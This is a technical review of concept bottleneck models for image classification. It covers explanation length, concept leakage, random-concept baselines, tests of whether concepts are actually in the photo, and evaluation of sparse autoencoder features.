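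How much accuracy a model loses when it uses few concepts depends largely on which concepts it has. On CUB, Rao and colleagues' model is 18 percentage points worse at an NCC of 5 than on average, while M-CBM is only half a point worse. Rao and colleagues took their concepts from a general collection of captioned photos, and they say these are too coarse for details such as the body parts of birds. A model can separate CUB's 200 species by combining many coarse concepts, but not with only five. In their own experiments on broader datasets, such as ImageNet and Places365, Rao and colleagues found that models could use very few concepts per decision with only a small loss of accuracy.

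M-CBM takes its concepts from the network it is meant to explain, which already classifies the photos well. At an NCC of 5, it is still 3 points less accurate than that network on CUB, 4 points on ImageNet and nearly 7 on the skin lesions. A doctor might reasonably decide that using so few concepts isn't worth losing that much accuracy.

A drop in accuracy from using fewer concepts doesn't always matter, because some of the accuracy that longer explanations add doesn't come from what the concepts mean. On CUB, at an NCC of 10 or more, M-CBM was only about as accurate as a version that used random words as concepts.

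### Missing causes, synonyms and lopsided weights

A short explanation can leave out a concept that the reader needs. In the worked example, "stove", "tiled wall", "pan" and "sink" make up 95% of the total contribution. The cut-off excludes "chef", the concept that someone looking for faults most needs to see. "Chef" contributes little here, but it could determine the model's prediction for a photo in which the stove is hidden.

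Ruling out negative contributions, as Shi and colleagues do, also means their model can't count a bathtub as evidence against "kitchen". Readers may not miss such evidence much. Srivastava and colleagues consider explanations based on absent concepts, such as "NOT a black and white color scheme", less informative. They found that absent concepts made up 23.1% of the label-free CBM's top five concepts on CUB but only 0.56% of VLG-CBM's. However, the absence of a feature can distinguish two similar species, and an explanation that omits it is then incomplete.

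Every count discussed so far treats "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen design" as three concepts, although they mean nearly the same thing. Peirone and colleagues grouped the 15,000 concepts in SpLiCE's vocabulary into 120 clusters of related terms, one of which contains all three. In the median image class, GRACE's 25 strongest concepts came from 16 clusters, and from only 9 when the researchers removed the part of GRACE that dampens synonyms. The clusters are broad, with "staring" and "admiring" in the same one, so they somewhat exaggerate the repetition. Still, two models with equally long lists of concepts can differ greatly in how many distinct ideas they use.

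Synonyms also make the choice of concepts partly arbitrary. If two concepts have nearly identical activations, a penalty on weights tends to keep one and drop the other from the explanation, even though both words describe the photo equally well. A small change in the training data can reverse which one is kept.

One remedy is to merge similar terms before training. De Santis and colleagues merge only names whose embeddings are almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.98). Peirone and colleagues go much further in the smaller of their video vocabularies, where they replace "brush", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" with "clean". This removes repetition, but it also loses distinctions a viewer would see, such as the one between mopping a floor and brushing a coat.

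Another remedy is to remove words that add little to the rest. Peirone and colleagues first calculated how many independent directions account for 50% or 90% of the variation in the word embeddings. They then selected that many words, each time adding the one that those already selected represented least well. The next table shows how this affected GRACE's agreement with human ratings of video similarity, measured as a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

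| Vocabulary | Words | Agreement with human ratings | CRM@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,139 | 56.3 | 0.73 |
| 90% of the variation | 343 | 51.4 | 0.99 |
| 50% of the variation | 79 | 42.1 | 1.00 |

Peirone and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary can be compressed heavily without significant loss. This is roughly true for the 343 words, which are a sixth of the vocabulary and retain about nine tenths of the agreement, but with 79 words the agreement falls by a quarter. The rise in CRM@50 is also less impressive than it looks for the 79 words, because the top 50 would hold 63% of the total even if all the weights were equal. With 343 equally weighted words, the top 50 would hold only 15%, so the CRM@50 of 0.99 for that vocabulary reflects concentrated weights.

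An explanation that puts most of its weight on a few concepts is easy to read, but an error in one of them matters more. Peirone and colleagues observed that SpLiCE tends to concentrate its weight in this way. They took pairs of similar videos, set one concept's weight to zero to imitate an error, rescaled the others and compared the videos again. SpLiCE's similarity score dropped sharply, while GRACE's barely changed. The evidence is a few example pairs, and it doesn't establish that GRACE's concepts are more accurate. If a video filmed in a garage had its weight spread over "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen design", all three concepts would be wrong, but removing one would make little difference.

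## Why can meaningless concepts still give high accuracy?

Concept bottlenecks can classify accurately even when their concepts are meaningless, so the accuracy that papers usually report is not enough to show that the concepts are useful. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings, such as "yeoxs", or with Roman law terms, such as "jurisprudentes". On ImageNet100, a common type of bottleneck still classified more than 85% of the photos correctly, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier with no bottleneck and 1% for guessing. No photo shows a "yeoxs", so the accuracy has to come from something other than the concepts' meaning.

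### Two linear layers make one

Most recent bottlenecks start from a trained vision network that turns each photo into a list of numbers, called features. A concept layer computes each concept's score as a weighted sum of the features, and a final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores. If *z* holds the features, *V* the weights of the concept layer and *W* those of the final layer, then:

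*a* = *Vz*,  *y* = *Wa* = (*WV*)*z*

The product *WV* is a single matrix, so the model is a linear classifier on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and find it in several influential designs, including the label-free CBM. Training the two layers one after the other doesn't avoid the problem, because the finished model is still their product.

The concepts could still matter if they limited which classifiers the product can express, but a small example shows how easily that limit disappears. Suppose a vision network has only two features: *z*₁, which is high for kitchens, and *z*₂, which is high for bathrooms. A sensible classifier gives them the weights (1, −1), so the kitchen score is *z*₁ − *z*₂. Now add two concepts with arbitrary weights and names from Roman law:

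"emperor" = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂
"military" = *z*₁ + *z*₂

To rebuild the original classifier, the final layer needs a weight *p* for "emperor" and a weight *q* for "military" such that 2*p* + *q* = 1 and *p* + *q* = −1, which gives *p* = 2 and *q* = −3. For a photo with features (3, 1), the original kitchen score is 2. The bottleneck scores "emperor" at 7 and "military" at 4, which gives the same kitchen score, 2 × 7 − 3 × 4 = 2. The explanation would list contributions to "kitchen" of +14 from "emperor" and −12 from "military". Any other pair of directions would also work, provided neither is a multiple of the other.

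### How many random concepts are enough?

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this. They consider any linear classifier with weights *w* on *d* features, and a concept layer of *k* concepts whose weights are random draws from a bell curve. *E*(*k*) is the average squared difference between the original classifier's score and that of the best classifier built on the random concepts. The theorem states that

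*E*(*k*) ≤ *λ* (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 if *k* ≥ *d*

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *λ* is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. The reason is geometric. The random concepts cover *k* of the *d* dimensions, and the final layer can reproduce whatever part of *w* lies in those dimensions, which is a share of *k*/*d* of its squared length on average.

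The same problem can also arise with real concepts, even though their weights aren't random. Any *d* concepts are enough for exact reconstruction if none of their scores is a weighted sum of the others. Vision networks typically produce between 512 and 2,048 features, while the vocabularies that language models write for bottlenecks can contain up to ten thousand concepts, as Debole and colleagues point out. Enlarging the vocabulary therefore makes accuracy less informative about the words, even as it helps cover what is in the photos.

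The theorem concerns errors in the score, and a classifier can pick the right class well before those errors reach zero. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. An ordinary CBM on CLIP embeddings reached 90% accuracy with only 64 random concepts, far fewer than the embedding has dimensions.

### Random concepts as a baseline

Random concepts have no meaning, so their accuracy is a better baseline than guessing. To measure it, Srivastava and colleagues left the concept layer at its random starting values and trained only the final layer. They used NEC = 5, which allows an average of five concepts with nonzero weights per class.

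| Dataset | Vision network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB | trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the last row, random concepts beat a published method, the label-free CBM, by 15 percentage points. They also beat it on accuracy averaged over six levels of NEC from 5 to 30 (73.4% against 69.1%). Much of this advantage comes from the features, because the network had already been trained to tell the 200 species apart, and even a random mixture of its features contains a lot of information about them. The label-free CBM trains its concept layer to match CLIP's scores, which on CUB barely distinguish present attributes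 from absent ones, and it probably loses useful information in the process.

The two CUB rows show why a random baseline can't be carried over from one vision network to another. VLG-CBM beats random concepts by 35 points with CLIP but by only 7 with the other network, even though its accuracy is higher there (75.8% versus 60.4%).

LM4CV, the bottleneck with a small vocabulary, did worse than random concepts on all four datasets with CLIP, reaching only 3.6% accuracy on CUB. LM4CV connects every concept to every class, so NEC = 5 leaves it with five concepts in total, while the random model could use a different five for each species from a pool of 512. The result therefore doesn't show that LM4CV's words are worse than random ones. A fair baseline should have as many random concepts as the tested model has real ones, and the same kind of final layer.

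### Leakage

The linearity problem is a special case of leakage, where concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts convey. Leakage can occur without two linear layers or a huge vocabulary. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which a CBM classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers had removed all the 3s and 4s from the data, so both concepts were false for every image, but the model's accuracy was still about 69%.

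Lockhart and colleagues built a simpler case to show the mechanism. Their data form four clusters, and a single concept is true of the upper two. A detector that scores each cluster by its height might produce these values:

| Height of the cluster | Concept present? | Detector's score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0.88 | B |
| 1 | yes | 0.73 | A |
| −1 | no | 0.27 | B |
| −2 | no | 0.12 | A |

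Knowing only whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class, because each answer includes one cluster from each class. But the exact score identifies the cluster, and therefore the class. In the experiment, a classifier that used the scores was 85.6% accurate, while one that used only yes-or-no answers was 49.5% accurate. A reader would take 0.73 and 0.88 as slightly different degrees of confidence, but the final layer uses them to tell the classes apart.

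### Comparing predicted concepts with true ones

If concept labels are available, we can train one classifier on the model's concept scores and another on the true labels. Any advantage of the first suggests leakage. Debole and colleagues developed this into a score called LEAK:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier on the model's scores for the first concept and another on its true labels, and subtract the second classifier's F1 score from the first's. Count a negative gap as zero.
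3. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, up to the full set.
4. Average the gaps, then divide by 1 minus the average F1 score of the classifiers trained on true labels.

Starting with the weakest concepts makes leakage easier to see, because their true labels are poor predictors of the class. Suppose there are two concepts, and classifiers trained on true labels score 0.5 and 0.8, while those trained on predictions score 0.7 and 0.8. The average gap is 0.1 and the divisor is 0.35, so LEAK is 0.29 out of a maximum of 1.

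CelebA, one of the three datasets in the next table, contains photos of celebrities' faces. The task was to predict the gender label from 39 other attributes.

| | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on the dataset's concept labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Even the CBM trained on the proper labels leaks on all three datasets. On CelebA, "big lips" and "bald" seem to have been its leakiest concepts. VLG-CBM's class predictions on Shapes3D were close to random, so its concepts had hardly any information to leak, which explains its low leakage score there.

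The near-zero leakage scores on CUB are harder to believe, given how well random concepts do there. The scores are probably this low because Debole and colleagues used CUB's class-level labels as the reference. A classifier can look up the species from those labels, so predicted concept scores have no room to do better. Per-image labels reverse the comparison, because Saralajew and colleagues obtained only 37.5% accuracy from the true attributes, far below the accuracy of ordinary CBMs. The same model can therefore appear to have no leakage or a lot of it, depending on which "true" labels serve as the reference.

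### Measuring leakage as information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) replaces classifiers with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottlenecks, uses this version of its concept-task leakage score:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*A*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)] / *H*(*Y*))

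*A*ᵢ is the model's score for concept *i*, *C*ᵢ is the concept's true label, *Y* is the class and *H*(*Y*) is the total uncertainty about the class. In the four-cluster example, the true label gives 0 bits of information about the class and the exact score gives the full 1 bit, so the leakage is 1. A model's overall leakage is the average over its concepts.

A second score, inter-concept leakage, applies the same subtraction to pairs of concepts. Chefs and stoves often appear together, so a correct "chef" label already carries some information about stoves. Inter-concept leakage is any additional information about stoves in the predicted "chef" score. Debole and colleagues tested for it with a related measure, the oracle impurity score, which is 0 when the predicted concepts are related to one another just as the true ones are. The ordinary CBM had the lowest score on each dataset (0.08 to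 0.13), and the three bottlenecks that rely on vision-language models scored between 0.10 and 0.20.

Averaging over single concepts can badly underestimate how much the concepts reveal together. In the example with "emperor" and "military", suppose the two features are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. "Military" alone then predicts the class no better than a coin toss, and "emperor" alone is right about 60% of the time. The average of their individual leakage would be close to zero, even though the two together predict the class correctly every time.

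In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this by treating all the concepts together. They measure how much knowing the model's scores reduces uncertainty about the class when all the true concepts are already known. To do this, they train one classifier with the scores and one without, and use them to estimate the uncertainty in each case. On synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage, the estimates nearly always rose and fell with it, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which is impossible for true leakage. They tested the measure almost entirely on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well it would work on a dataset like CUB.

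### Shuffled labels and a model's own answers

Another test checks whether accuracy drops when the concepts no longer match the photos. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels among the training photos, so a photo of a kitchen might receive the labels of a beach. Labels that often occur together still do, but they no longer describe the photo. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

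The label-free CBM classified 65.3% of the CIFAR-100 photos correctly with shuffled labels and 64.8% with the right ones. With shuffled labels, a hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no answers to the final layer, fell to 1.0%. Its detectors could learn only how common each concept was, so the final layer received the same input for every photo. The label-free CBM rescales its concept scores before classifying, which magnifies tiny differences between photos. It normally discards concepts it can't predict, and this filter would have removed all the shuffled ones, so the experiment ran without it. The filter can catch concepts that are pure noise, but a concept that passes it can still leak.

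Skirzyński and colleagues used a test that needs neither labels nor retraining. They rounded the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 and passed the results to the final layer. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so a model that relied only on presence should lose little accuracy.

Skirzyński and colleagues used the robots from their synthetic benchmark and three concept sets that software had chosen or labelled. On all three sets, correcting the concepts made the CBM worse. With concepts labelled by CLIP, setting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, in a task where guessing gives 50%. Rounding the model's own answers to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, so the loss did not come from errors in the new values. The researchers conclude that the final layer had relied on leaked information in the exact scores. Part of the drop could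 also have occurred because the final layer was not trained on scores of exactly 0 and 1. Retraining it on rounded scores would show how accurate the model can be using only yes-or-no answers.

### What the remedies leave open

Limiting the number of concepts makes random ones less effective. With the network trained on ImageNet, random concepts averaged 62.0% accuracy over the six levels of NEC, but only 41.5% at NEC = 5. *Concept Flow Models* extends this idea by arranging the decision as a tree with separate concepts at each branch. With 64 random concepts in total, this tree reached 75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for the ordinary CBM. The lower accuracy is an improvement, but it is still far above the 10% that guessing would give.

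Limiting the weights also can't help if the training labels leak the class into the concept scores. De Santis and colleagues attribute VLG-CBM's remaining leakage to this, because its labelling procedure depends on each photo's class. Srivastava and colleagues' baseline doesn't detect this problem because its concept layer is untrained and so doesn't use the labelling procedure.

Hard concepts replace exact scores with yes-or-no answers, which removes the information hidden in the scores, often with little loss of accuracy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard concepts as an improvised limit on how much information can pass through. The limit is loose because eight yes-or-no answers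 can give each of 256 classes a different code. Saralajew and colleagues warn that hard concepts can still identify the species when a model learns from labels that are identical for the whole species.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. If a stove is half hidden, a score of 0.5 reflects the evidence better than a yes or no. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep this information by running the detector many times with random parts switched off, rounding each answer and averaging the results. On toy data where uncertainty about the concept was a real clue to the class, accuracy rose from 51.9% with plain hard concepts to 95.2%. On the four clusters, where only leakage could help, it stayed at 49.7%.

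Tapli and colleagues address the linearity problem by splitting the concept layer into two layers and setting negative values between them to zero, so the model is no longer equivalent to a single linear classifier. On ImageNet100, this model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts and roughly 25 points less, about 60%, with random strings. Accuracy now depends on the concepts, which is an improvement, but 60% is still very high for random strings when there are 100 classes.

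So much accuracy may remain because the second half of the concept layer and the final layer are both linear. They still merge into one layer, which makes the result an ordinary two-layer network. The concepts influence this network mainly because the concept layer learns to predict their scores before the final layer is trained. Tapli and colleagues also train the final layer to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck, which raises accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% but could reward leakage. They say these models need further testing for leakage.

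Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photo each concept detector could use. In an ordinary network, the detector for "black wings" has access to the whole bird, so it can respond to the species. When the researchers used a network whose features each cover only a small patch of the photo, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable from the true attributes. Also training the concept scores to predict the species raised this accuracy again but made the concepts less accurate. Even with small patches, some detectors for the wings, body and tail responded to the head when the labels were species-level.

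Some designs deliberately let more information through. Concept embedding models (CEMs) give each concept a whole vector instead of one score, and Saralajew and colleagues found that a CEM's predictions can't be reconstructed from the scores it shows the user. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), leakage can be useful, and even necessary, when the concept set is incomplete. If "stove" is missing from the set, leaked information about stoves may still let the model predict correctly. That is a good reason to tolerate leakage in a classifier that mainly needs to be accurate, but the explanation will still be wrong, because it will attribute the stove's influence to some other concept.

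### Interpretable features from untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Researchers often judge an SAE on a language model by how well it rebuilds the model's activations and how well automatically written descriptions of its features predict when those features are active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models of many sizes with SAEs trained on copies of those models with randomised weights. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs received similar scores, although the randomised models had learned nothing.

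A random network still receives real text, and its activations still depend on which words the text contains. A feature that is active for the word "north" is easy to describe and predict whether or not the network has learned anything about directions. The explanation for random concepts is similar. Random weights scramble the input but preserve much of its structure, which a trained layer on top can recover.

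The result concerns average scores, so it doesn't show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless. Trained models may well contain more abstract features that these scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues therefore call the usual measures useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with randomised models and new measures of how abstract a feature is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since compared SAEs with random baselines. For image models, an equivalent check is to train an SAE on an untrained vision network and name its features in the usual way. If those names seem as convincing as the trained network's, then convincing names aren't evidence of what the trained network has learned.

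### Controls for an accuracy claim

A claim that a bottleneck is accurate because of its concepts needs at least these comparisons, all with the same vision network and the same limit on the number of concepts:

- **No bottleneck.** A linear classifier on the features shows how much accuracy is available without any concepts.
- **Random directions.** An untrained concept layer of the same size shows how much accuracy the final layer can recover from arbitrary mixtures of the features. The result should be an average over several random draws.
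- **Random names.** Meaningless words should go through the entire procedure, including any automatic labelling. This tests for leakage through the labels, as in VLG-CBM, which random directions miss.
- **Shuffled labels.** If the model learns from concept labels, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the labels belong to other photos.
- **Rounded scores.** The final layer should keep most of its accuracy when it receives only the model's yes-or-no answers, ideally after retraining on them.

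On CUB with the species-trained network, the first two comparisons give 76.7% accuracy without a bottleneck and 68.9% with random directions. The choice of concepts can therefore add at most about 8 points, of which VLG-CBM gains 7 and the label-free CBM none. This narrow range makes CUB with such a network a poor test of whether concepts matter, even though it produces some of the highest accuracies in the literature. With CLIP features, random directions reach only 25.4%, so good concepts could raise accuracy much more.

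A bottleneck can pass all of these tests with concepts that are wrong for the photo. For example, a "chef" score that is high in every kitchen, even when no chef is present, predicts kitchens well. A random word or a shuffled label would not, and rounding the "chef" score to a yes wouldn't hurt accuracy.

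## How can concepts that do not belong to the scene be detected?

A "chef" score that is high for every photo of a kitchen can pass all the accuracy controls, so we have to compare the score with the photo to find the error. We can look for a chef in the photo, check which part of the photo the score depends on, or add and remove a chef and see how the score changes. These tests detect scene-irrelevant concepts but not spurious correlates, such as the water around a ship, because the water is in the photo.

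### Where scene-irrelevant concepts come from

One reason a detector may report a concept that is absent from the scene is that the concept often appeared alongside a present one in the training data. Suppose half of the training photos show kitchens, every kitchen has a stove, 95% of the kitchens also have a chef, and no other photo has either. A "chef" detector that responds only to stoves is then wrong for just 2.5% of the photos, which are the kitchens without a chef. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) prove in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* that if a concept is correlated closely enough with others, a detector can predict it with low error from the others alone.

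More varied training data should help. Raman and colleagues compared photos with the same true label for a concept and measured how far the predicted scores could differ. The differences shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts. However, the training sets with more combinations also contained more photos, so variety may not explain the whole reduction.

A second cause is that CLIP encodes the whole photo as a single vector. A stove, a worktop and a row of pans can bring that vector close to the one for "chef" even when nobody is in the room. Concept sets written by language models make this more likely. These models are typically prompted to describe what a class looks like, so they list properties that usually go with the class, which a particular photo may not show.

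Some words in a vocabulary describe things that no photo can show. Language models suggest sounds and tastes, like the bird call on LaBo's list. Taking words from captions doesn't prevent this. Peirone and colleagues built GRACE's image vocabulary from ImageNet captions, and "temperature" and "heartbeat" were among the strongest concepts for digital clocks. (A photo can show a display with a temperature on it, so even this category has borderline cases.)

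The last cause is forced choice. If the vocabulary has no word for what is in the photo, the method picks the nearest one. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internal direction of CLIP that represents a red apple. If "red" and "apple" are the only words available, choosing the closest match loses half the meaning. GRACE's weights always add up to 1, so some words must receive weight even if none fits. This may be why "casio g", apparently part of a watch's name, is among the strongest concepts for cassette players and oscilloscopes as well as digital watches. Peirone and colleagues observe that it often activates for devices with digital displays.

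It is harder to say why "tokyo" is the strongest concept for rickshaws, or why "chile" and "indonesia" rank so high for volcanoes. Peirone and colleagues interpret these as correlations between things and places. But they report averages for a few classes, without saying how many photos received each word or where the photos were taken. Photos with known locations would answer this. If "chile" is as active for volcanoes in Iceland as for those in Chile, it is responding to volcanoes in general.

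### Checking whether the concept is in the photo

The simplest test compares the active concepts with labels or with the output of an object detector. A detector such as Grounding DINO also draws a box around what it finds, so a person can quickly check the result. Debole and colleagues' comparison showed that the reliability of such a detector depends heavily on the kind of image.

The choice of photos matters as much as the choice of labels. A "chef" score that is higher for staffed kitchens than for empty beaches may be responding to the kitchen. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by comparing photos of the same class. They call it concept hallucination when a model infers a concept from context although the photo doesn't show it. Their test has four steps:

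1. Choose a class, a concept that usually goes with it, and a second class that never has the concept.
2. Collect photos of the first class with the concept, photos of the first class without it, and photos of the second class.
3. Compute the average CLIP similarity between each group and the name of the concept.
4. Repeat this with ten random samples, and count how often a group without the concept scores higher than the group with it.

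The concepts were parts of objects in ImageNet, parts of birds in CUB, and architectural elements such as arches in MonumAI, a collection of photos of monuments.

| | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

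Random guessing would have a failure rate of 0.5. On ImageNet, the average score for a concept is only 0.17 lower in photos where the concept is missing than in photos of the same class where it is visible. The score is another 4.36 lower in photos that lack the concept and also belong to a different class. CLIP's score for "paw" therefore depends mostly on whether the photo shows an animal that has paws, and hardly at all on whether the paws are visible.

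The test may exaggerate the problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that close-ups tend to raise CLIP's scores, and that the photos without the concept include many more of them. For example, a close-up of an animal's head leaves out its paws. Matching the photos for scale would make the comparison fairer. The concepts were also mostly parts, and CLIP may be better at detecting whole things, such as a person in a kitchen.

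A false concept matters most when it contributes heavily to the decision. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore rank the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class and check only the top one, three or five. Their concept existence metric is the share of these concepts that are labeled as present, which is concept precision for a short list. They applied it to a post-hoc CBM on the 112-attribute version of CUB. This type of model uses concept activation vectors to derive its concept scores from a trained network.

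| Concepts ranked by | Top 1 present | Top 3 present | Top 5 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Weight for the class | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Contribution (score × weight) | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

The concepts with the highest scores are usually present, but the concept that contributes most is absent from half of the photos. For a photo of an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. Testing only the concept scores would have made the model's explanations look much better than they are.

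Scores in a post-hoc CBM can be negative, which complicates the test. Suppose the redstart scores −2 for "white throat" and the class has a weight of −1.5 for it. The contribution is +3, so the model has correctly used the lack of a white throat as evidence, but the metric would still count the concept as an error. Some of the gap between 84% and 49% may come from such cases, so the test should separate concepts that contribute by being present from those that contribute by being absent. The display should do the same, since a reader who sees "white throat" at the top of a list will assume that the model detected one.

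### Checking which part of the photo the score depends on

A model can report a concept correctly without responding to the part of the photo that shows it. For example, it may report a crow's black wings because it recognised the crow by its head. Raman and colleagues test for this by covering the region that shows the concept and measuring how much the concept's score changes, then doing the same with the region of an unrelated concept. The score for "tail colour" should change a lot when the tail is covered and very little when the head is.

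For CUB, the blacked-out region was a circle around the marked centre of each body part, excluding points closer to another part. For COCO, it was the box that comes with the dataset. The table gives the average change in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Model | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
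| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, the choice of which region to cover made almost no difference. In one example, the model's prediction of the tail's colour stayed the same with the tail blacked out. The model can probably infer the species from the rest of the bird, and the tail's colour from the species. CUB's class-level labels encourage this. The ordinary CBM did better on COCO, perhaps because the objects in a scene are harder to predict from one another than the parts of a bird.

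Small changes in both columns, like those of the concept embedding model, do not show good localisation, since a score that never changes would have zeros in both. Black patches are also unusual in photos, so a model may react to the patch itself. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with patches of average colour and confirmed their findings.

They also tried a harsher test, in which a search algorithm looks for the changes outside a concept's region that alter its score the most. The pictures contained triangles and squares, and the shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another. A seven-layer CBM classified the pictures perfectly, yet the search could move its concept scores across the full range from 0 to 1. The same model did well when they covered the shapes instead. Covering the right shape changed a concept's score by 0.500 on average, while covering an unrelated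 one changed it by 0.052. The search shows that other regions can affect a score under artificial changes, but covering regions is more informative for explaining ordinary photos.

Heat maps are another way to check location. Aysel and colleagues compute one for each concept by weighting each of the network's last feature maps by the corresponding entry of the concept activation vector. They keep the strongest part of the heat map and check whether it contains the marked centre of the right body part. The next table compares their results for the concept that contributes most with what a randomly placed region of the same size would achieve.

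| Share of the photo kept | Contains the right body part | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The heat maps do only slightly better than random regions, and a map that always marked the middle of the photo might do as well, since the bird is usually there. In one photo, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body. The maps are much coarser than the photos, which makes small parts hard to locate, but this can't explain why the map for "blue crown" in another photo highlighted an area around the leg.

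Kazmierczak and colleagues use location to test CLIP's scores and, in a method called CHILI, to correct them. Most of a CLIP score is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the photo. Each head's contributions form a map of the photo. CHILI compares these maps with outlines of the concepts in labelled photos, gives more weight to heads whose maps overlap the outlines, and uses the weighted sum as the new score.

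| | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for presence, original CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| AUC for presence, CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| Class accuracy, original CLIP score | 74.67% | 73.55% | 65.05% |
| Class accuracy, CHILI | 74.34% | 72.80% | 64.90% |

The AUC here measures how well the scores separate photos with the concept from photos of the same class without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CHILI improves the AUC on all three datasets and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck doesn't need most of the context. But the new scores still barely separate the two groups, so accuracy may have changed little because the scores still contain most of the contextual information.

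An absent concept has no region to cover, but covering other objects in the photo can show what its score depends on. If covering the stove lowers the score for "chef", that score depended on the stove. The test doesn't work for concepts such as "indoors", which are properties of the whole photo.

### Editing the photo

Editing a photo can change one property and keep everything else realistic, whereas covering a region removes information and leaves the photo looking odd. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to build two collections of photo pairs. synCUB has 2,933 pairs of bird photos that differ in one attribute, such as a plain breast that becomes spotted. synCOCO has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the second photo lacks one kind of object.

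The researchers first match the features of a sparse autoencoder to concepts. For each concept, they select up to three features that together are active for the photos labelled with it and inactive for the others. They treat the concept as on if at least one of those features is active. Then they compare each photo with its edited version:

Δ_add = average of (on after the edit − on before) for the attribute that the edit adds
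Δ_rem = average of (on after the edit − on before) for the attribute that the edit removes

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

"On" counts as 1 and "off" as 0. If a plain breast becomes spotted, "spotted breast" should switch on (+1) and "plain breast" should switch off (−1), giving the pair the maximum score of 2. synCOCO only removes objects, so its maximum is 1. If an edit removes the chef from a kitchen but the "chef" features stay active, the pair scores 0.

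TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, as it should. An existing score, based on the similarity of a feature's top images, hardly distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders. The test also revealed errors that comparison with the labels had missed. On COCO, autoencoders with larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size most responded less well to the edits. A feature can evidently match the labels by tracking something that accompanies the object.

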